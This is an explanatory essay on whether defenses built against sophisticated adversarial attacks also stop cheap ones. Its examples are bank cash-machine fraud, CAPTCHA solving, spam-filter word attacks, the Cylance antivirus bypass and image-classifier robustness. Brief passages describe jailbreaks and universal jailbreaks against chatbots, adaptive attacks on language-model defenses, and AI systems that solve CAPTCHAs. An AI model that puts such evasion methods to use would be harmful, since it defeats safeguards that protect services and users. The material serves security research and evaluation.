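# Do Defenses Built Against Sophisticated Attacks Also Stop Cheap Ones?

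## What makes an attack cheap, and what does it mean to defend against one?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a computer system to keep working properly while someone tries to make it fail. Much of the research concerns machine learning systems, such as image classifiers, spam and malware detectors, and more recently the language models behind chatbots. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make such a system err. Researchers often test a defense against a sophisticated attack, which can take days of computation and considerable expertise. People outside the laboratory can try something easier, and a defense that withstands a sophisticated attack sometimes fails against an easier one, though the reverse also happens.

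Papers on image classifiers often justify their work by imagining an attacker who alters a stop sign so slightly that people notice nothing, but a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked why anyone would bother. Making such a sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the model in the car. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and would, they wrote, be "100% successful". Wind already knocks signs over, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs however good the classifier is.

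Later measurements support the doubt about the subtle version. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the results of testing published attacks against commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, but they did not generalize, and overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected.

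### What the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend

A threat model states which attacker a defense is meant to stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) counts computational effort among the capabilities, which makes an attack's cost part of the threat model.

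Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls everything in between gray-box. Seeing the parameters matters because it lets the attacker compute gradients, which show how to slightly change each part of an input to increase the model's error. Black-box access also varies, since some systems reveal a score for every possible answer and others reveal only the final answer.

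The attacker's capabilities define an action space, the set of inputs or moves available to them. Attacks that change the input in similar ways form an attack family. Small pixel noise is one family, rotations are another, and conversations that mislead a chatbot over several turns are a third. The attack budget is the queries, computation, money or hours that an evaluation allows the attacker. Evaluators report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which the attack achieves its goal, but this rate means little unless they also report the budget.

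Whether an attack is cheap depends on which resources the budget counts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) studies attackers who copy a model by training another one on its answers. Its threat model specifies the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts and the interface, but does not count anything done on the attacker's own computers. That suits an attacker with plenty of hardware, but one with a single laptop would rank the same attacks differently.

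A static attack is fixed in advance, without feedback from the system. An adaptive attack takes the particular defense into account. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works (Kerckhoffs' principle), and Carlini and colleagues think a defense must stop non-adaptive attacks but that doing so is very limited evidence that it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that developers of language-model defenses still test them on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, inputs that once got some model to give help it was meant to refuse. Whether an attack is static or adaptive doesn't determine whether it is cheap. Someone who rewords a request after a refusal is adapting with almost no effort, while a fixed string of characters may be the product of a long computation.

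### Small changes and how to measure them

Most work on defending image classifiers in the 2010s assumed one action space. The attacker receives an ordinary picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ and may add a change $\delta$ whose size stays within a limit $\epsilon$. This is a norm-bounded perturbation, and the worst one is

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

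The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the formula gives the permitted change that makes the answer most wrong. Finding that change exactly is usually intractable, so researchers approximate it by following gradients, and a poor search makes a defense look stronger than it is.

The subscript $p$ stands for the way of measuring size. The L-infinity measure is the largest change to any single pixel. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their sign. Take a strip of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1:

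| Change to the strip | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Brighten one pixel by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shift the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 by one pixel, to 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

An L-infinity limit of 0.1 permits the first change and forbids the second, even though the two are the same size under L1. The shift scores the maximum on all three measures, yet people hardly see a whole photograph move sideways by one pixel. Gilmer and colleagues use this example to argue that the measures are a poor proxy for human perception.

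Adversarial training, the best-known defense, builds on the same formula. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets it out as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner search finds a damaging version of each training picture, and the outer step adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to classify it correctly. Repeating the search takes a lot of computation, and NIST notes that this training usually lowers accuracy on clean data somewhat. The model also trains only on changes within the limit somebody chose.

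Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest model of this kind for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against changes outside the limit it was trained for. The model was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and many attempts by other researchers to break it within that limit had failed. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, with no access to the model's parameters or training data, produced an error after a median of six queries. A second attack altered only background pixels and reduced the model's robustness to 0%. Anyone looking at the pictures would notice the changes at once and still read the digit. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how much effort it takes to make, and an attack that takes little effort can still be effective.

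### Five action spaces

Defenders need a way to describe attacks that aren't limited to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are allowed to submit, from most to least restricted.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that no human can detect it | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
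| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks to a human like a real input | A hidden command to a voice assistant inside an advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam; malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirated stream shows why the second row is so much wider than the first. The pirate crops the picture or films a television screen to get past software that checks for copyrighted video. Viewers can see the changes but don't mind, because they are on the pirate's side. The paper reports finding no compelling case for the first row, which is the closest to what most of the defense literature studied. Attackers often benefit from being inconspicuous, but when an invisible change fails, they can use a visible one.

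Norm-bounded tests are still useful. Carlini and colleagues concede that passing them does not establish robustness against realistic threats, but argue that a model that fails them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Such tests are mostly unavailable for language models. A bound makes sense for images because a small change to a picture should not change the right answer, but a chatbot should never produce dangerous instructions, whatever the input. Researchers therefore almost always leave the attacker's input unbounded, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, so jailbreaks belong in the bottom row of the table.

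### The parts of the cost

Cost has several components, and an attack can be cheap in one and expensive in another.

Even attacks on the same chatbot differ in how much computation they use. According to *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), an attack that wraps a request in ready-made templates needs little computation beyond running the target. A method that uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt must also run that model at every step. A gradient-based method has to test 128 candidate changes per step, and on large models those tests account for most of the computation.

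Attacks differ widely in how many queries they need, and systems differ in how many they allow. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient-based attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a suffix of just 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The random line takes six. Even six is a lot on a social media site that bans people the first time they upload a prohibited picture.

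Money often represents the other components, since a price per query or per hour of computing converts them into one figure. Time is different because its value depends on the attacker's goal. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft document from the EU's cybersecurity agency for testing smartcards, gives two examples. An attack that takes a week to extract the keys from a lost card is useless if the operator deactivates them within days, but a year's work may be worthwhile if the card holds keys that the whole system shares.

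Skill and access are harder to quantify, and they determine whether many would-be attackers can carry out an attack. Attackers can also make up for a lack of either with other resources. For example, an attacker who cannot see inside a model can use computation to train a substitute and attack that instead.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

An attack takes resources at two stages, first when someone discovers it and again when someone, perhaps another person, repeats it. ENISA requires smartcard evaluators to distinguish between the two. "Identification" covers creating the attack and demonstrating that it works, while "exploitation" covers repeating it on another card from a script, which may have been published on the internet. The extreme case is a master key common to all cards, which may take specialists months to extract but leaves nothing to work out afterward. ENISA assumes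 that the first attacker shares everything, but acknowledges that this is the worst case, because rival criminal organizations may prefer to keep a profitable method to themselves.

In software, the gap between the effort of devising an attack and of repeating it is especially wide. *Class Breaks*, by the security writer Schneier, describes how one clever person can find a flaw and write a program that automates the attack, opening a whole class of systems. Some sophisticated attacks on image classifiers are also reusable. Researchers have computed universal perturbations, single patterns of faint noise that cause errors when added to most images, and NIST notes that these work across different network designs. The equivalent for chatbots is a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding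 such a method, on the reasoning that an attacker may need only one. Knocking over stop signs, by contrast, is easy to think of, but someone has to go to every junction to do it.

Whether an attack counts as cheap therefore depends on who is attacking and when. Someone who downloads a finished tool only has to look the attack up. Security professionals have long derided such people as "script kiddies". Schneier writes in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that their number grew as ready-made tools spread and is now growing dramatically because AI systems can carry out attacks with minimal prompting. A defense that relied on attackers' lack of skill has lost some of its effectiveness, even if the defense itself has not changed.

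### Should the simple attacker come first?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that simple attacks matter, partly because people really use them. They collected pictures that ordinary users had posted after fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a costume. Some of these amount to what Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack easier.

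The paper also argues on logical grounds that an expert with full knowledge of the model can draw random lines too, so a defense that fails against the amateur also fails against the expert. This holds only if both have the same action space. If the rules limit the expert to changes of 0.3 per pixel, the expert can't draw the line, and a defense that stops this expert may never have been tested against the amateur's attack. For testing, the paper recommends leaving some families of changes out of the defense's design and using them only at the end, as held-out attack families.

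Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in a section of his own. He argues that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. A model may have errors that almost never occur by chance but that a simple gradient calculation finds nearly every time. He would settle the trade-off by estimating how often attackers are present. In one comparison he cites, a hardened model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

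Nasr and colleagues instead grant the attacker large computing resources throughout, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense should not be considered secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That is a sound rule for deciding whether to trust a defense, but it gives little guidance on what to repair first.

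### Two meanings of "transfer"

Whether protection against experts also stops amateurs depends on robustness transfer, the degree to which protection gained against one family of attacks helps against another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that transfer can fail even across a small set of image changes, and that training against one type of change sometimes leaves a model more vulnerable to others. Establishing when protection does carry over requires evidence from several fields.

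The literature also uses "transfer" in another sense. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, transferability means that an adversarial example made to fool one model also fools another. This helps the attacker and is why attacking a substitute model can work. Robustness transfer concerns a single model facing different attacks, and more of it helps the defender.

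## Has computer security seen strong defenses fail to simple attacks?

Banks ran into this problem long before machine learning researchers did. By the early 1990s, banks were the largest users of cryptography after governments, and one of their main uses for it was protecting cash machines.

### Cash machines

A cash machine has to check that the PIN a customer types belongs to the card. In the most common design, the bank encrypted the account number with a secret key and derived the four-digit PIN from the result. Anyone with the key could work out every customer's PIN, so the designers concentrated on keeping the key secret. The industry had brought in cryptographers from government and prepared for criminals with the skills of a signals intelligence agency.

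*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) described what the criminals really did. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, interviewed former bank employees and criminals for a case in which he was advising customers who were suing their banks over withdrawals they denied making. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. In New York, a fired cash-machine technician watched people enter their PINs, copied account numbers from discarded receipts onto blank cards, and stole over $80,000. Theft of cards from the mail accounted for an estimated 30% of all British payment card losses. One bank kept staff theft low by requiring two employees to handle unissued cards and PINs together. Losses rose tenfold after a manager abolished the rule to cut costs.

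A later version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that only two of hundreds of documented failures of cash-machine security involved a skilled technical attack. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications processor to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting. The main causes of disputed withdrawals were software bugs, theft from the mail and theft by bank staff, so many involved no attack. Even the official error rate, which lawyers had pushed up to one transaction in 34,000, implied about 30,000 wrongly processed withdrawals a year in Britain.

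These counts are limited because Anderson was working for the plaintiffs and a highly skilled thief may leave no evidence to document. Still, only two cases out of hundreds were found, and the share would remain low even if a fair number were missed.

Confidence in the cryptography also made simple thefts easier to get away with. British banks told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. The bank didn't believe the victim in Hastings, and the theft came to light only because the clerk felt guilty and confessed. A police sergeant in Sheffield was suspended for almost a year over a withdrawal that somebody else had made. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) reports that 2,000 people eventually sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds.

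### Puzzles for telling people from programs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. In the classic version, the visitor types a string of distorted letters. Through the 2000s, researchers wrote programs to read the letters, and websites responded by distorting them more. Spammers who wanted thousands of free email accounts found it easier to pay people to read the letters.

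Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought answers over about five months from eight services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles, and some workers earned as little as $0.50 per thousand. The median answer took 14 seconds. At all but one service, 86–89% of answers were correct. A program written to read one popular type, reCaptcha, got 30% right on puzzles from early 2008 and 18% on puzzles from late 2009.

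The websites had largely defeated programs that solved their puzzles automatically. A site can replace its puzzle quickly, and the attacker then has to write a new program. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have to use a program that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time over 65 million times before it became cheaper than hiring people. The owner of one service had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time". But an attacker could still pay people $1,000 to solve a million puzzles.

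AI models can now solve many types of CAPTCHA. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) still found every model well behind people, who solved 93.3% of its puzzles, and the best model cost $66.40 for one run through the set. By December, the models tested in *COGNITION* (2025) were solving many common types for less than 10 cents per success, although six harder types cost ten to a hundred times more. Ten cents is still much more than the tenth of a cent that the cheapest human answers cost in 2010.

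*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026), which Schneier (2026) summarized in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, describes a more recent system that lowers the cost by learning as it works. It combines a small, fast image detector with a general model that handles both images and text. The general model attempts the puzzles that the detector can't handle, and its answers are used to train the detector, which usually learns a new type of puzzle after one or two encounters. Together they solved 85.4% of puzzles across 16 types.

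The study also tested a sophisticated defense, in which the website makes adversarial examples by altering its images to fool the detector. This could reduce the detector's accuracy to 0%, but the alterations had no effect on the general model, and the solver used that model's answers to retrain the detector. In a simulated year with new alterations every month, the solver recovered every time. A website can therefore no longer count on new puzzles to force the attacker to pay for a new program.

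Some puzzles still stop strong models. In September 2026, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier) and *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto) covered an Anthropic security report in which one of the company's Claude models failed a simple image puzzle. The model had to find the shape that didn't match the others, and it went back and forth for so long that the puzzle expired. This is a single incident, but it fits the large differences in cost between puzzle types that *COGNITION* found.

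### Innocent words in spam

Spam filters failed in a different way, because spammers could defeat the filter itself without finding a way around it. A statistical filter learns from labeled messages which words are more common in spam and which in legitimate mail. The naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the 2000s, scores a message by adding up the evidence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

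The first term reflects how common spam is. Each $X_i$ is a feature of the message, such as whether it contains a particular word. Words typical of spam raise the score and words typical of legitimate mail lower it. The filter blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. Because the score is a sum, a spammer can leave the advertisement unchanged and offset its spam-like words by adding enough words typical of legitimate mail.

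In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words this takes. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are trained specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail. On ordinary mail, with both filters set to block 10% of legitimate messages, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam.

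The crudest version of the attack, adding random dictionary words, made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) also cites this result as evidence that random or common words don't work. Better-chosen words did get spam past the filter. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages the spammer has to send first in brackets.

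| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public collections of spam and ordinary text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing words on the filter until enough of them help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searching for the most effective words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The first method is a static attack and needs no access to the filter. The other two are adaptive black-box attacks, in which the spammer sends test messages and sees only whether each one gets through. Against these two, the filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail did much worse than the other, and nine words could defeat it.

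Whether the adaptive attacks are cheap depends on the number of targets. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but think even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Retraining the filters also repaired the damage. Under an attack with the most effective words, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam than before and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining on messages that included attacked spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally, with or without the attack. This works only if retraining takes less time than finding new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" it does.

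### An antivirus program with a soft spot for a game

Fourteen years later, a commercial antivirus product, Cylance's PROTECT, turned out to have much the same weakness. It used machine learning to recognize malware nobody had seen before. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that the company said it could detect malicious files two years before anyone created them. A test that Cylance commissioned gave this claim some support, since a 2015 version of the software detected malicious programs that first appeared in 2016 and 2018.

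Researchers at Skylight Cyber, a small company in Sydney, bought a copy of Cylance's PROTECT and took it apart to see how it scored files. The program examined millions of features, so they expected to spend weeks or months finding the ones that mattered most. Then they noticed that Cylance had given special treatment to certain legitimate programs, including an online game, apparently to prevent false alarms. When they attached some text from the game to malicious files, without changing the malicious code, PROTECT classified most of the files as harmless and failed to stop them when the researchers ran them.

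Vice reported that about 84% of a sample of 384 malicious files got past Cylance's antivirus software. Skylight, in a statement in the AI Incident Database, put the share at close to 90% and said that the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 all got through. According to SC Media, Cylance disputed the name "universal bypass" and found a success rate of 50% in its internal tests. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who can try another file. The CERT Coordination Center, a US center that tracks software flaws, concluded in its public warning *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

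Finding the bypass took skilled people and extensive reverse engineering, but repeating it took almost no skill. Skylight kept the game's name secret to give Cylance time to respond, and Cylance released a fix within three days of the announcement. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop that text and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still gave attackers enough ways to evade detection. It advised customers to add other layers of detection, and developers to keep using traditional methods alongside machine learning.

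### The weakest link

Anderson concluded that the banks' threat model was "completely wrong". Designers had worked on attacks that were possible and neglected the ones that were likely. Behind this is an old argument in security, that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. If an attacker can choose among several routes with costs $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the cost of breaking in is

$$C = \min(c_1, \dots, c_n)$$

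Making a route more expensive raises $C$ only if that route is the cheapest, and only until another becomes cheaper. Anderson cites an estimate that breaking one of the keys banks used to exchange data would take about £30,000 of specialist computer time. Stealing an envelope from a shared hallway costs almost nothing, and it would have been just as easy if a bank had doubled the cost of breaking the key.

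The best reply is that strong cryptography would produce this same pattern if it worked. Suppose the banks had sent every PIN over the phone lines unencrypted. Tapping the lines might then have been the easiest way to steal, and many more thieves would have copied the engineer in Japan. On this view, encryption made tapping harder, so thieves turned to the mail, and anyone who counted only successful thefts would find hardly any that involved code-breaking. The value of a defense is the difference between $C$ with it and $C$ without it, and a list of successful attacks only gives evidence about $C$ with it.

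If the reply is right and good cryptography kept thieves away from the keys, thieves should have attacked the keys at banks that protected them badly. Many banks did. By late 1990, only 300 of at least 1,000 American bank processing centers had bought security modules, the tamper-resistant computers that hide keys from a bank's own programmers. One network of more than forty banks "encrypted" its data for five years by adding a constant to it. Yet neither of the two skilled attacks in Anderson's count involved breaking a cipher. Most thieves had easier options even where the cryptography was poor, so the expensive equipment can't have diverted them.

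The test is imperfect, because thieves may not have known which banks were weak, and even bad encryption can deter people. Basic protection of secret keys was also worth having. At one bank, programmers never set up proper keys, and technicians found that they could work out customers' PINs on their test equipment. Some of them sold this service to local criminals. The emphasis on expert code-breakers still looks misplaced, given that banks were mailing cards to unlocked hallways and dropping the two-person rule. The best evidence is the tenfold rise in losses after one bank abolished that rule, which measures what a simple procedure had been preventing, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for the cryptography.

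The displacement argument is much stronger for CAPTCHAs, and Motoyama and colleagues make it themselves. They treat a CAPTCHA as a business cost for the attacker. Using another study's estimate that a spam message for pharmaceuticals earned about $0.00001, they calculated that at $1 per thousand puzzles, a new email account pays for itself only after about 100 messages. Spammers who earn less per message, or lose their accounts sooner, have no reason to start. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, because it comes from one study of a different way of sending spam. But a website can use it to decide when to add stricter checks that annoy real users more, such as confirming a phone number. Google was already doing this for suspicious sign-ups, and its email accounts, which had sold for about $8 per thousand on the underground market, became hard to find at any price.

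A CAPTCHA can't cost attackers much more than paying people to solve it. Once software can't read the letters and attackers hire people instead, distorting the letters further mostly bothers legitimate visitors. A harder puzzle does raise the price somewhat. One service charged $4 per thousand, instead of $2, for picking out the cats in a set of photographs. Using CAPTCHAs therefore worked, but making the letters ever harder to read was mostly wasted effort. If self-training AI solvers become cheaper than the workers, attackers' costs will fall again, and websites will have to bring in the stricter checks earlier.

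Displacement does little to excuse the failures of the spam filters or Cylance's program. It describes attackers going around a barrier that holds, but these attackers submitted exactly the kind of input the defense was supposed to classify, and the defense misclassified it. Spam filters are still useful because they stop spammers who don't adapt and make the others do some work. The mistake was choosing filters by their accuracy on mail from people who weren't trying to beat them. In Cylance's case, the research on unfamiliar malware had produced something useful. The company's chief scientist told Vice that the product also used traditional detection rules, but that the machine learning took precedence. Cylance was wrong to let one score with a known bias toward certain programs override the other checks.

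A bank in 1993 had good reason to fix its mail and staff procedures first, but it would have needed stronger cryptography later. Anderson warns that threats can change suddenly. In many countries, organized crime ignored cash machines for years, and losses shot up once it took an interest. He thought organized crime could easily afford £30,000 for a key, and that a criminal organization might one day build a machine to get keys. Fixing the mail and staff procedures would make that investment more attractive, because the easier thefts would be gone.

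## Do image classifiers hardened against optimized noise resist simple changes?

Image classifiers allow a more controlled test than banks or spam filters do. A researcher can train the same network twice, once normally and once with adversarial training, and show both versions the same altered pictures. Many researchers made this comparison between 2017 and 2023, usually hardening the network against small pixel noise under an L-infinity limit. They used the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (tiny color photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more categories). Adversarial training made the networks more resistant to some simple changes, made no difference for others, and made the networks much more vulnerable to a few.

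### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied an attack that anyone with a photo editor could carry out. The attacker rotates the image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to about a tenth of its width and height, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared four ways of choosing the rotation and shift: picking at random, trying ten random choices and keeping the most damaging, searching a grid of 775 combinations, and running a white-box search that follows gradients for 200 steps. The first three need only the model's outputs.

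| Accuracy | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, hardened | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 33.2% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

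On CIFAR-10, hardening made almost no difference. Ten random tries cut both models' accuracy to about 20%, and the hardened model's small lead on the full grid matters little at 6% accuracy. On MNIST, hardening made the model much more vulnerable, nearly all of it to shifts. The two models scored about the same when the attacker could only rotate the digits, but when the attacker could only shift them, the full grid left the standard model at 89.8% and the hardened one at 34.1%.

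The gradient search lowered accuracy less than ten random guesses did on every model, even though it had full access to the parameters. An attacker using rotations and shifts chooses only three numbers, and the model's error rises and falls irregularly as they change, so a search that climbs from one starting point soon gets stuck at a poor local maximum. The same kind of search works well with pixel noise, where the attacker chooses thousands of numbers. An evaluator who relied on the more sophisticated method would have measured the hardened CIFAR-10 model's accuracy at 33%, but ten random guesses lowered it to 19%.

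Rotating or shifting a picture also cuts off its edges, so the models might have lost information they needed. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. The full grid still reduced standard models' accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Even a one-pixel shift is a large change under the usual norms, because each pixel takes its neighbor's value and the two can differ sharply at an edge. For example, if a digit 1 is a white stroke two pixels wide and 20 tall, moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels from black to white and another 20 from white to black. The L-infinity size of this change is 1, more than three times the limit of 0.3 used to train the MNIST model.

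The same shift has an L2 size of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, while noise of 0.3 on each of the 784 pixels has an L2 size of 8.4. The shift is therefore smaller in L2 than noise the model had trained to withstand, but it changes only 40 pixels.

Models can learn to handle rotations and shifts if they train on them. Engstrom and colleagues made ten random versions of each training picture and trained on the one the model did worst on, which took about six times as long as normal training. Accuracy on the full grid of rotations and shifts rose to 69% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet. Adding a vote over several randomly moved copies of each picture raised the best results to 82% and 56%. Combining pixel noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the two families exploit separate weaknesses.

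### The cut-off in the MNIST model

The hardened MNIST model probably did so badly because it had learned a shortcut. Most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black (close to 0) or nearly white (close to 1), so a network can remove small noise by treating every pixel below a cut-off as black and every pixel above it as white. If the cut-off is 0.5, a black pixel that an attacker brightens by 0.3 still counts as black. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) cites earlier research that found the model seems to work this way.

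A cut-off doesn't protect against an attacker who changes a few pixels from black to white. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 rules out such changes, but L1 and L2 limits allow them if the attacker leaves most other pixels alone. For example, an L1 limit of 10 allows the attacker to turn ten pixels from black to white. Sharma and Chen broke the model in 2017 with an attack based on L1. The random lines that fooled such a model after a median of six queries also turn dark pixels bright, so the same explanation fits them.

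Random changes that nobody had optimized were enough to expose the problem, as Ford and colleagues found when they compared the hardened model with a standard one:

| Random change to the digits | Standard | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Pepper noise, which replaces scattered pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise on every pixel | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Gaussian noise limited to the 100 main ways digits vary | 63.3% | 47.1% |
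| Smooth warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, about one black pixel in twenty would be rounded to white, though most of the noise would disappear. The model's learned defense depended on the exact limit its designers chose. MNIST makes this shortcut unusually easy. Photographs have plenty of gray, so a network can't round them to black and white without losing most of the picture.

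### Why hardening helps with random noise

On photographs, protection against optimized noise does carry over to random noise, and Ford and colleagues give a geometric reason. Think of every possible picture as a point in space, with one dimension for each pixel value. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, and everything beyond the boundary is an error. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of a correctly classified picture, and suppose the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions wrong. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

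$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% it equals about −2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noisy pictures themselves are much farther from the original. Their typical distance is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, and a CIFAR-10 picture has $n = 3{,}072$ values, which gives 5.5. A model that makes only one mistake in a hundred under random noise therefore has an error more than twenty times closer than the noise, for anyone who knows how to look for it.

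Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and found that the formula roughly held for most pictures. They also use a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy pictures wrong, and $\mu$ is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within the distance $d$ of an error.

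Pushing the nearest error farther away should therefore normally reduce mistakes under random noise too. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did both. Training on random noise also did both, but it helped more with random noise and less with optimized noise. In this case, a defense against a sophisticated attack also protects against a very simple one. However, the argument depends on the noise being Gaussian, and the prediction failed for the MNIST model because its cut-off makes its boundary far from flat.

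### Fog, contrast and the frequency account

Researchers use CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 common corruptions at five severity levels, to test how well models classify damaged images. Ford and colleagues used it to compare three copies of one network. The figures below are averages over the five levels.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarially trained | Trained on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
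| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raised the average accuracy but lowered accuracy in fog by 18 points. In the thickest fog, the adversarially trained model's accuracy was 44%, against 77% for the standard model. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, report that adversarial training also lowered accuracy on undamaged pictures by about nine points. That could account for the loss on brightness but only half of the loss in fog. The contrast result is less certain, because Ford and colleagues found a loss of 15 points while Yin and colleagues, whose standard model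 scored only 82% on contrast, found a loss of 5.

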